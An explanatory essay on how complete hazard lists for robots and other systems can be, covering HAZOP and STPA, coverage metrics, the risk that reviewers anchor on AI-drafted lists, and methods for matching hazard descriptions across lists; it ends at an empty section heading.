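# How complete can an AI system's own list of possible harms be?

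## What it means for a list of harms to be complete

Hazard identification means listing what could go wrong with a system before anything does. Engineers do it for chemical plants, aircraft, reactors and medical devices, usually in teams and with a written procedure. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) calls it the first and most crucial step in risk assessment. Nobody estimates the likelihood of a hazard that isn't on the list, or pays for a safeguard against it. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now draft these lists too.

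*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) presents SafeGate, a system that checks a command before a robot acts on it. A language model receives the command, a description of the room, a profile of the person the robot serves and a statement of what the robot can do, and it has to identify all foreseeable hazards. Suppose a home robot is told to help an elderly woman out of her chair, and the model lists twelve hazards, all of them sensible. How would anyone know whether it had missed one?

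One way to judge whether a list of harms is complete is to compare it with somebody else's. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) compares two lists of hazards for MIRAS, a robotic walking frame that helps patients in elderly care centres to stand up, walk and sit down. A workshop of robotics experts and a safety analyst found 6 hazards. An analyst who went through the robot's design element by element found the same 6 and 10 more. One of the 10 was that the robot might get in the way of medical staff during an intervention, which could matter a good deal in an emergency.

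### Harms, hazards and scores

A harm is damage to people, property, the environment or society. A hazard is a condition or system state that can lead to harm, and a scenario is a sequence that runs from a cause through a hazard to a harm. In one MIRAS scenario, the battery is too low, but the robot starts lifting the patient anyway. It stops halfway, and the patient falls.

Even here people can disagree about which part is the hazard. Guiochet lists the fall, but another analyst might list the robot stopping halfway. Guiochet blames the standard definition, "potential source of harm", which fits both causes and consequences. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard more strictly, as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. Under this definition, a release of toxic gas from a chemical plant is a hazard even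 if the wind carries the gas away from everyone.

To score a list one needs a reference list, meaning the set of hazards that it ought to contain, and a matching rule for deciding when two descriptions name the same hazard. Two scores then follow:

coverage = hazards on the reference list that the list contains ÷ all hazards on the reference list

precision = valid hazards on the list ÷ all items on the list

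The workshop found 6 of the 16 hazards on the full MIRAS list, a coverage of about 38%. The element-by-element analysis covers all 16, but this is almost no evidence that it is complete, because the same analysis produced the list. Guiochet does not claim that the method finds every hazard.

Precision also matters, because anyone can raise coverage by writing down everything that comes to mind. In one example from *SafetyALFRED* (2026), a test of how models plan household tasks safely, a model warned that a robot carrying a metal kettle near hot burners might drop it onto the hot surface. *SafetyALFRED* classes this as a misidentified hazard, caused by too much caution. But a valid hazard that is missing from the reference list should count in favour of the AI's list, so somebody has to judge extra items on their merits.

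### HAZOP and STPA

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, came out of the chemical industry around 1970. A team takes each part of a design and combines its parameters with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For example, "flow" with "reverse" gives a product running backwards through a pipe. The team then asks what could cause that, what would follow and what would prevent it. The MIRAS analyst used a version that applies guide words to descriptions of how people use the robot. Applying six guide words to the nine conditions of the standing-up operation alone gives 54 possible deviations. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten oil and gas operators in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*. The paper points out that HAZOP gives a high level of completeness in the deviations, which leads only potentially to completeness in the hazards. A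 team can identify the right deviation and still miss the hazard it leads to.

In STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts start by naming the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then model who or what controls what, look for unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios that would produce those actions. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sorts unsafe control actions by type: a controller fails to give a command, gives one that causes a hazard, gives one too early, too late or out of order, or stops one too soon or keeps it up too long. The method suits accidents caused by design flaws rather than random part failures. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking. Its software did not simulate the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to rest, so pilots waiting to feel the dip pressed the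 pedals longer and harder than they would in a real aircraft.

Both methods use a grid and require the analyst to consider every cell. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built this into an STPA program that runs on language models. The program creates a cell for each combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model has to fill it or explain why nothing belongs there. They call this completeness by construction, and the description is accurate for the grid. But the model first draws the control structure in free text, and the program builds the grid from that. If the model leaves out that a night nurse can also switch the robot off, the grid will have no cells for the nurse, even if every cell it does have is filled.

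### Complete relative to what

So a list of harms can be complete only relative to something, even when that is left unstated. The first such thing is the description of the system. SafeGate has its model identify the hazards that an action and an object carry in any setting, and then those that the particular room adds. A list for "bring the tea" could include every general hazard and still omit the loose rug by the door. The diagrams behind the MIRAS analysis do not record the lighting, as Guiochet notes, although the same manoeuvre may be riskier in the dark.

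The boundary determines which parts of the world and which harms the list covers. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing it around whatever the designers have some control over. For a nuclear plant, that includes the release of radioactive material but not the wind. Guiochet left out electrocution and explosion because machine standards already cover them. A prompt can also set the boundary. One prompt in *ARGOS* (2026) casts a language model as a safety engineer for home robots and restricts it strictly to the starting scenario and the robot's stated capabilities, which excludes anything the robot does outside its specification.

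Whether a list is complete depends on which kinds of harm it is meant to cover. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) applied HAZOP-style guide words to the ethical hazards of Ari, a humanoid robot for home assistance. It recorded 21 instances of ethical hazards across two functions and the robot's physical design, including loss of privacy, deception and loss of autonomy. A list of physical injuries could be complete and contain none of these. BS 8611, the British standard on robot ethics that served as the reference list, did not fully cover two of the hazards. One of them involved an assumed function in which Ari notices from a person's face that they might be lonely and offers a video call. The hazard is that Ari keeps prompting a person who is not lonely until they start to doubt their own feelings. The participants were the five researchers themselves, and they ran out of time,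 so there is no reason to treat 21 as the maximum.

Broad entries probably do more than anything else to make a list look more complete than it is. Leveson and Thomas give "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" as one system-level hazard, then split it into ten more specific ones, such as braking too weakly on landing or steering too little to follow a taxiway. An analyst who wrote only the general hazard would have full coverage at that level and, on a strict reading, none at the specific level. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than seven to ten broad hazards, partly because gaps are harder to spot in a long list, but only as a starting point. A list for the home-care robot can look finished once it includes "collision" and "privacy loss". But in the MIRAS study, 28 entries in the tables for use cases and message sequences lead to a collision between robot and patient,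 and a designer could not tell from the word "collision" alone which of those routes to block.

*SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that do hazard analysis for cars, includes a case where a model identified the same hazard as the experts but left out details of the scenario. The experts described a car that unexpectedly generates drive force on a downhill urban road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a car that accelerates unexpectedly on a straight urban road and hits the vehicle in front. The model's version omits the slope and the distance, which can affect whether a driver could still keep control.

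A list of harms describes a system as analysts understood it on a particular date. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) warns that an analysis can lose much of its value when the built system differs from the design, or from what the analysts thought the design was. Rushton and colleagues found little evidence that larger modifications, measured by cost or time, pose greater threats. They also found that operators vary in how far they examine start-up, shutdown and maintenance separately from normal operation, though these periods are likely to be more dangerous.

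### Counting hazards and weighing them

In the 1970s, a study known as WASH-1400 estimated the risk of nuclear reactor accidents by tracing sequences of failures, and critics asked how its analysts could know that they had all the sequences. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, answered that it was "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense". In their view, analysts needed reasonable assurance that only small contributions to the risk were missing. They considered an omission significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

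That is a different standard from coverage by count. Let *p* be the probability that a hazard causes harm over some period and *s* the severity of the harm when it does, so that *p × s* is the expected loss from that hazard. Weighted coverage is then

weighted coverage = sum of *p × s* over the reference hazards on the list ÷ sum of *p × s* over all reference hazards

Suppose a reference list has ten hazards with a total expected loss of 100 units. Eight of them account for 5 units each and the other two for 30 each. A list with only the eight small hazards has a counted coverage of 80% but a weighted coverage of 40%. A list with only the two large hazards has a counted coverage of 20% and a weighted coverage of 60%.

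The longer list fails the review group's rule because its hazards add up to 40 units when the true figure is 100, which is off by a factor of 2.5. The shorter list passes because it is off by a factor of about 1.7.

Weights are hard to obtain. Guiochet found that estimates of likelihood and consequence are usually too complex or impossible to obtain when hazard lists are being written. Lewis and colleagues had a year to study reactors and could not tell whether WASH-1400's probability for a core meltdown was too high or too low. One fallback is to weight by severity alone, which makes sense where probabilities would be guesswork or where some harms are unacceptable at any likelihood. Counting harms avoids the need for estimates, but it gives a caught sleeve the same weight as a broken hip.

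### Three kinds of omission

Some omissions are hazards that somebody already knows about. They may be recorded in a standard or a file of past incidents, or a nurse may remember them, but they are missing from the list because nobody asked or because the analysts set them aside, as Guiochet did with electrocution. Consulting more sources and more people will usually help. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty in risk assessment (NUREG-1855) also allows a bounding analysis, in which the analyst assumes the worst about the missing item and shows that the total risk would hardly change. The analyst can do this only for an item they can name.

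Other hazards follow from the design, but nobody has derived them yet. One example is the walking frame that obstructs medical staff. The analyst found this hazard by going through the description of how people would use the robot, which contained all the information needed. More labour helps here, whether it comes from people or from a model that can check a long list of deviations with the same thoroughness throughout.

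The last group of harms depends on facts that nobody has yet. For example, a year after MIRAS arrives, a care centre could change to a disinfectant that slowly makes the handles slippery. Nobody could find this combination in the standards or infer it from the drawings.

No check before deployment can prove that hazards of this last sort are absent. Suppose that everything the analysts have on the day of the check, including drawings, test results and standards, would be the same whether or not the disinfectant ruins the handles. A check can use only what the analysts have, so it returns the same verdict in both cases, and a verdict of "nothing missing" is false if the disinfectant does ruin them. Testing helps by turning unknown facts into known ones, but the argument also applies to whatever is still unknown. Even a long record of use provides little evidence that rare failures are absent.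 Rushton and colleagues judged that some fifteen years of satisfactory offshore operation would not be enough evidence that such problems do not exist.

Harms that nobody has identified can still be allowed for. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on safety margins to cover unrecognised contributors to risk. Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between independent lists. It can suggest how many findable hazards every team missed, but not how many hazards no team was in a position to find. An incident retrospective compares an old list with what later went wrong, so it is only possible after something has gone wrong. Lewis and colleagues disagreed about how much to worry. Some thought that unidentified sequences would raise the reactor estimate by a small multiple at most, while others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

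### When the system on the list is the AI

In most of this work a language model lists the hazards of something else, such as a car, a robot or an infusion pump. Tetteh and colleagues had their program analyse its own design, and it raised hazards that an analysis of a braking system would not, such as a model call that nobody logs or a report emailed with errors still unresolved. But as they say, these are properties of the tool around the model. There is much less information from which to derive how the model itself will behave. Khlaaf (2023) observes in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns and not what it learns. An analyst can identify many of a walking frame's hazards from its drawings, but fewer of a trained model's hazards follow from any document, and more of them depend on facts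 that emerge only in testing and use.

The boundary is also harder to draw. Khlaaf argues that the risks of a general-purpose model are intractable to assess without a defined operating domain, because the model has too many possible applications, and proposes assessing each intended use separately. Asking a model to list "its own" hazards is therefore underspecified until someone decides whether "its own" refers to the trained network, the program around it, or a particular installation, such as one in a care home.

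## Why reading a list does not reveal what is missing

The usual way to check a hazard list is to have an experienced person read it. This tests precision fairly well, because the reader can see and question every invalid hazard, but it tests coverage poorly. Suppose a physiotherapist reads the twelve hazards for the robot that helps a woman out of her chair and agrees with all of them, but the list omits that the woman's oxygen tube could catch on the robot's arm. Nothing on the page will remind the physiotherapist of the tube, so she has to think of it herself while focusing on the twelve listed hazards.

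### The car that would not start

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that the same three psychologists had published in 1978. The experiment tested whether people notice when a list of causes has gaps. It used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. The full tree, for a car that would not start, had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, mischief and all other problems.

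Some college students saw the full tree, and others saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. Each student imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start and estimated how many delays fell under each branch. The instructions warned that the named branches probably did not cover everything.

The 93 students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of the delays to the starting system, ignition and mischief combined, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students whose tree lacked those three branches would have attributed about 47% to "all other problems" if they had noticed the gaps, but they attributed 14%. Another group's tree had no branch for the battery, which students with the full tree considered the most common cause, and that group also added far too little to "all other problems".

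| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share that should have gone there | Portion of the missing share that people moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The mechanics were professionals with about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share and students with the same tree moved 16%. But the samples were small, and the mechanics still gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see.

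A second study found the same pattern. People who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. If hazard lists work the same way, a list with gaps will make the system look safer than a complete list would.

The experiment is an imperfect model of hazard review. The "right" answer was the average of other people's guesses, not a figure from repair records. Also, nobody asked the participants to name what was missing. A mechanic asked to do so would probably have thought of the starter motor, but by searching for causes rather than by reading the tree.

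A reader who checks a list line by line is especially likely to miss a hazard that connects several entries. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables were too close together. A list could have correctly described the failure of each system and still omitted the fire.

### Why people underrate what is missing

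Slovic and colleagues explain such results by availability: people judge something as likely when it comes to mind easily, and causes missing from the diagram do not come to mind. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) instead proposes that people start by giving every category an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

The full car tree had seven categories and the pruned trees had four, so an equal share for each category rises from 14% to 25%, a factor of about 1.8. Among the students whose tree lacked the starting system, the share for "all other problems" rose by the same factor. It rose by a factor of 2.9 among the students whose tree lacked the battery branch and by 3.6 among the mechanics, which is consistent with those people adjusting further for what they knew. In its own five studies, the 2005 paper found that the effect shrinks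 as people know more about the subject, but that even top experts in decision analysis are susceptible to it.

*Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) reviews a replication of a related experiment with 603 participants. Of eleven effects, seven were in the same direction as in the original but weaker, and two were indistinguishable from zero.

There is also evidence for availability. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* looked separately at how people think up causes and how they sort them into branches, and found that availability was a broad problem that ambiguous causes or branches made worse. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but, much like the mechanics, still did not adjust completely.

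The explanations have different consequences for a review. If people start from equal shares, asking a reviewer how much of the risk lies outside a list is of little use, because on a form with nineteen headings and a box for "other", the reviewer would start from 5% whatever the system was. If availability is the cause, giving the reviewer something that brings other hazards to mind, such as another team's list, should help.

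### When a language model writes the first draft

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that a hazard analysis drafted by an AI narrows the thinking of the engineer who reviews it. He proposes four mechanisms, with care robots for elderly people as his main example. First, the draft shapes what the engineer counts as a relevant failure. If it lists only mechanical faults and collisions, the engineer may never consider how someone with dementia will react to the robot. Second, checking the draft's entries draws attention away from looking for missing ones, because checking is a bounded task with visible progress and the search is open-ended. Third, an engineer who does find an extra hazard may doubt it, since the AI has seen many more analyses and did not mention it. Fourth, managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule.

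The first three are close to what psychologists call automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Adding a missing hazard always takes extra effort, because the reviewer has to think of it and write the entry.

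Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work. He measures quality by coverage of the complete set of safety-critical issues, which nobody has in practice. In his example, a person working alone covers 85% of the issues and the AI alone covers 65%.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | The AI writes a list and people review it | 68% |
| Independent | People and the AI write separate lists without seeing each other's, and a lead analyst merges them | 88% |
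| Tool | People do the analysis and the AI does the formatting, cross-referencing and paperwork | 84% |
| Human-first | A person writes a list and the AI then looks for gaps in it | 90% |

Only the serial arrangement exposes reviewers to all four mechanisms, and Siddique considers it the dominant one in practice. Let *a* be the AI's coverage on its own, and *h* the coverage of a person working alone with enough time. Let *t* be the share of the normal time that reviewers get, and *r* the share of their ability to find new hazards that they keep after seeing the AI's list. With *k* reviewers,

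expected coverage = *a* + (1 − *a*) × [1 − (1 − *r* × *t* × *h*)^*k*]

The first *a* is the share of hazards that the AI found, assuming reviewers keep all of them. The rest is the share it missed, multiplied by the chance that at least one reviewer finds a given missed hazard.

Siddique calculates *r* by multiplying 0.8 for framing, 0.3 for the effort left after checking entries, and 0.7 for the extra finds that the reviewer doesn't discard out of self-doubt, which gives 0.168. He sets *t* at 0.6. A single reviewer has a chance of 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 0.086, of finding a hazard that the AI missed. Out of 100 hazards, the AI finds 65 and the reviewer adds 3 of the other 35, for a total of 68. The same person working alone would have found 85.

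All of these numbers are assumptions. Siddique calls the values illustrative and says nobody has measured the four mechanisms in safety engineering. He doubts that safety analysis can be benchmarked the way coding can, but he calls for controlled studies of the mechanisms.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Reviewers in the example keep only about a tenth of their ability to find new hazards, once framing, attention, doubt and lost time are counted. If they kept more than two thirds, the serial arrangement would beat a person working alone. It would also do so with a better AI. By the formula, the AI would have to find 84% of the hazards, although the paper gives the threshold as 74%.

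The comparison between arrangements is also uneven, because the 88% for independent work comes from three people and an AI, while the 68% for serial work comes from one person and an AI. With equal numbers of people, independent work would still do better, by 84% to 68% with one person and by 88% to 73% with three. The 84% is slightly below the 85% for a person working alone because Siddique adds an allowance for shared blind spots only when he models independent work.

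The 90% coverage for the human-first arrangement assumes that the person has full time to write the first list. With the 40% cut from the serial example, coverage would fall to about 67%. On these numbers, a team gains nothing by letting the person go first if it also shortens the schedule that much.

### Reviewers who start from an AI's list

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested something close to the serial arrangement, using software defects instead of hazards. They planted 48 issues in twelve small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developer started from scratch in a third of the reviews and from a ChatGPT review in another third. In the rest, the developer started from a review that contained every planted issue and that the researchers presented as machine-written.

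ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from these reviews found a median of 50%, the same as developers who started from scratch. If they had found the remaining issues at the same 50% rate, they would have reached about 71%. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to what one saw first, may not explain the whole gap, because the issues ChatGPT missed could also be harder for people to find.

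But the developers with ChatGPT's review also stayed close to the places it pointed to. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines of code, against 484 for those who started from scratch. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in both conditions, so the group total was lower mainly because reviewers with ChatGPT's review overlapped more. This would make a second reviewer less useful. Developers who received the complete review usually ended with all the planted issues, but reading a poor review did little to help developers find what it had missed.

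ChatGPT's review led developers to report more issues in total, an average of 11.8 instead of 7.7. About 7.1 of the 11.8 came from the review, so the developers added fewer than 5 themselves. ChatGPT's other suggestions also tended to be less serious than the planted issues, with average severity ratings of 1.6 and 2.2 on a scale of 1 to 3 from two developers outside the study. One serious bug that ChatGPT missed made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal with base 8 instead of 16.

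These reviews came from GPT-4, which is far behind current models. A stronger model would presumably miss fewer issues, but people might not search any harder for the ones it still missed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that review code, still cites a controlled study with the same findings as a reason not to trust machine-written reviews too much.

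### Evidence that AI suggestions help

A medical trial gave a more favourable result. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to use a customised GPT-4 either from the start of a case or only after giving their own answers. Doctors scored 75% on average without the AI, 82% when they used it second and 85% when they used it from the start. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, but those who used it from the start did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

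The researchers designed the system to broaden the doctors' thinking. It suggested five diagnoses and seven next steps, where the task asked for three of each. When the system went second, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

These results fit Siddique's formula. The AI alone scored 87%, well above the doctors alone, and in the formula a person does no worse by starting from a draft that is better than their own work. It is less clear how far the trial applies to hazard lists, because a doctor can do well with a few good answers, while a hazard review is supposed to find every hazard.

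Automation bias may also be weaker among experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. This is encouraging for safety engineers, who are experts with a stake in the result. But an engineer who is good at rejecting bad suggestions could still miss a hazard that is not on the list.

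Reviewers may also want the AI to review the code first. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar Sweden tried one tool that showed them an AI review upfront and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred the upfront review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The study did not measure how many defects they found.

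Letting the person go first does not guarantee an independent second opinion either. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of cases where the prompt already contained those answers, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen any answers. An AI that reads an engineer's hazard list before writing its own may likewise repeat the list instead of finding its gaps. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the automated review only after they have submitted their own comments. The medical results suggest also keeping the reviewers' comments from the AI until it has finished its own list.

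## Deciding when two descriptions name the same hazard

Once an engineer and an AI have written separate lists, someone has to decide which entries the lists share. Scoring any list against a reference list requires the same decision, which can change the score a great deal. Yao, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *HomeSafeBench*, had AI models explore simulated homes and report hazards, then scored the same reports under two matching rules. The strict rule required the right type of hazard and the right object. The loose rule only compared the number of reported hazards of each type with the number present. Coverage for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 31% under the strict rule and 52% under the loose one.

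Suppose a microwave is in a walkway and the model reports a toaster there. The loose rule counts this as a trip hazard found, and the strict rule counts it as a miss plus a false alarm. The choice of rule can also change which model scores higher. On a score that combines coverage and precision, GLM-5V-Turbo was just ahead of Qwen-3.6-Plus under the strict rule (27.3 to 27.1) and behind it under the loose one (37.2 to 40.5).

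### Four classes of match

*Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, describes a UK Ministry of Defence project in which two contractors competed for the same equipment contract. Each kept a log of hazards, and independent safety auditors compared the two logs. The comparisons fell into four classes.

| Class | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording | Inadvertent operation of a certain function | The same function inadvertently activated |
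| Same meaning | Exposure to excessive noise | High audible noise level |
| One-to-many | Stressful working environment; inadequate training; inadequate electronic technical publications | Human error |
| No match | Exposure to excessive vibration | (nothing) |
| No match | (nothing) | Inadequate ventilation |

An experienced auditor needed very little time for the first two classes, though the noise example is harder than it looks. Caseley and colleagues note that one could read its first description as a cause and its second as the hazard itself. The second could also include the danger that noise reveals a friendly position to an enemy, while the first covers only harm to the operator's hearing. Treating the two as a match may therefore give Contractor 1 credit for a danger it never considered.

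One-to-many matches, such as the one between "human error" and Contractor 1's three hazards, caused the most difficulty.

One auditor compared the logs midway through the project, and another compared them at the end without seeing the first auditor's results. The logs had changed in between, so the study cannot show whether two auditors would match the same logs in the same way.

### When three hazards correspond to one

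Suppose one team lists 10 hazards and another lists 8. Five match one-to-one. Three others on the first list correspond to a single item on the second, as in the "human error" case. Two items on each list have no match.

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of hazards by multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the number of shared items. Ignoring the group of three gives 10 × 8 / 5 = 16. Merging the three into one hazard shortens the first list to 8 and raises the number of shared items to 6, which gives 8 × 8 / 6 = 10.7. There are at least two other options:

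| Treatment of the group | First list | Second list | Shared | Second list's coverage of the first | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 10 | 8 | 5 | 50% | 16 |
| Match one of the three and leave two unmatched | 10 | 8 | 6 | 60% | 13.3 |
| Merge the three into one | 8 | 8 | 6 | 75% | 10.7 |
| Split the one into three | 10 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 12.5 |

If the group is ignored, the two lists contain 13 different hazards, and the estimate implies that both teams missed another 3. If the three are merged, the same two lists contain 10 different hazards, and the estimate implies that less than one is missing.

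Merging seems the better choice for estimating a total, because it puts both lists at the same level of detail. For scoring coverage, it gives too much credit to broad entries such as "human error", which would count as covering the whole group. Caseley and colleagues warn that their estimate of the total relies on there being few problems with one-to-many matches.

### How far people agree on matches

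Researchers who test software for ease of use face the same difficulty, because evaluators describe the same problem in different words. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008) gave 52 novice evaluators the same set of problem descriptions and assigned each evaluator one of four techniques for matching them. One technique was to group problems that had similar solutions. Depending on the technique, evaluators formed different numbers of groups and put different problems together.

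Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novices test software and then match the problems they had found, both alone and in teams. Ten experts matched the same problems independently. Evaluators agreed on about 40% of problems, and the level of agreement was similar whoever did the matching. But the individuals, teams and experts fundamentally disagreed about which problems were similar. Two people can therefore report much the same overlap between two lists while disagreeing about which items the lists share. Hornbæk and Frøkjær suggest not assuming that a correct matching exists. That may be too pessimistic for a pair like "exposure to excessive noise" and "high audible noise level", but it seems right for a description like "human error".

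Matching descriptions as a group can lead people to merge hazards that are distinct. Hornbæk and Frøkjær found that working in teams seemed to improve agreement and that evaluators were happier with the results. However, *Problems of consolidating usability problems* (2008) reports that ten novices merged problems too readily when working together because they gave in to persuasion, which reduced the number of distinct problems. With hazard lists, this would tend to increase the overlap and make both lists look more complete. It would be safer for people to match the lists separately and record how often they agree before they discuss the differences.

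### Matching by computer

Two lists of 100 hazards have 10,000 possible pairs, so researchers often leave the matching to a program. The simplest method counts shared words. The program removes common words such as "to" and "the" from each description and then calculates the Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = number of words in both descriptions ÷ number of different words in the two together

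One method counts two descriptions as the same hazard if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Tetteh and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 in their STPA program, which compares hazard analyses from different language models.

The defence examples show how matching descriptions by shared words can go wrong. "Exposure to excessive noise" and "high audible noise level" share one word out of six, a similarity of 0.17, so the program would reject a pair that the auditors accepted. "Exposure to excessive noise" and "exposure to excessive vibration" share two words out of four, a similarity of 0.5. If those two descriptions were on different lists, the program would treat noise and vibration as the same hazard.

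Sentence embeddings are meant to capture meaning instead. A language model turns each description into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Descriptions with similar meanings should give arrows that point in similar directions. The program measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It then applies a threshold as before.

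In July 2026, Tetteh and colleagues reported how often word overlap and embeddings matched items in analyses by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two older OpenAI models. Word overlap matched 20% of hazards, while embeddings with a threshold of 0.5 matched 71%. Across losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and safety constraints, the match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points lower with word overlap than with embeddings. For controller names, the gap was only 3 points, presumably because both models tended to use the same names.

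Tetteh and colleagues conclude that word overlap undercounts paraphrases, and the gap is large enough to make that hard to doubt. The true match rate is less clear. They describe the embedding figure as an upper bound, and no safety engineers checked the results. Embeddings can also rate descriptions as very similar when they share a topic but differ in a crucial word, such as "the pump delivers too much" and "the pump delivers too little". Tetteh and colleagues also calculate the match rate by dividing the number of matches by the length of the longer list. If one model lists 10 hazards and another lists those 10 plus 40 more, the rate is 20%, even though the second list includes everything in the first.

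After calculating the similarities, the program still has to choose the pairs. Tetteh and colleagues' word-overlap matcher is greedy. It takes the most similar pair, sets both items aside and repeats. Suppose hazard A on one list has a similarity of 0.9 to hazard X on the other and 0.8 to hazard Y, while hazard B has 0.8 to X and 0.1 to Y. The matcher pairs A with X and leaves B without a match, although pairing A with Y and B with X would give two good matches. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset of experiments on a metal-coating process called cold spray, avoids this problem when it compares a model's list of experiments with a person's. Its program calculates the similarity of every possible pair, then finds the best one-to-one matching for the lists as a whole. But any one-to-one method leaves two of the three hazards under "human error" unmatched.

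### Language models as judges

A third method is to give both lists to a language model and ask it to match them. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the reported hazards and the reference hazards for each home and asked for the best one-to-one matches, with the option of "no match". The instructions set how lenient the matching should be, for example allowing "hair product" to match "deodorant" because both could describe a similar small plastic bottle.

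To find out whether such a judge is reliable, researchers compare its decisions with people's, but the percentage of agreement can mislead. Two lists of 20 hazards have 400 possible pairs, of which at most 20 can be one-to-one matches. If there are 20, a judge that rejects every pair will agree with a perfect human matcher 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

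Here *p* is the share of decisions on which two raters agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater's decision is yes. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the judge that rejects everything, *p* and *c* are both 0.95, so κ is 0. The correction for chance can be large. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of language models acting as counsellors, a model and human annotators agreed on 78% to 87% of decisions about which conversations were harmful, but κ was only 0.33 to 0.39.

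Tetteh and colleagues report a κ of 0.39 between a GPT-4o judge and a keyword scanner, on 270 decisions about whether an analysis covered particular safety principles. They call this agreement moderate, although *MHSafeEval*, using a common scale, calls values just below 0.39 fair. The result is a good reason to be wary of both instruments, but it doesn't measure how well either would agree with an expert matching two hazard lists.

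The evidence on single pairs is better. *EMBGuard* (2026), which presents a safety filter for household robots, compared GPT-4o with the majority view of three students on 100 cases, each with one predicted hazard and one reference hazard, and found a κ of 0.90. The researchers chose the cases so that GPT-4o accepted half of them as matches, which puts chance agreement at 50%, so this κ corresponds to 95% agreement. The same error rates would give a lower κ in a full comparison of two lists, where true matches are rare.

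In some of the disagreements, the judge wrongly rejected a match. People saw "tea towel across microwave door" and "sponge inside microwave door" as the same problem, a foreign object in the door, but the judge treated them as different. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) found the same tendency with software vulnerabilities. Its judge agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings, and both errors were rejections of true matches. The researchers also checked every match the judge accepted in the whole evaluation and found only one mistake. An overly strict judge understates coverage and inflates the estimated total. If it misses one true match in five and makes no other errors, the capture-recapture estimate rises by 25%.

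### Why SAFARI's judge had an easier task

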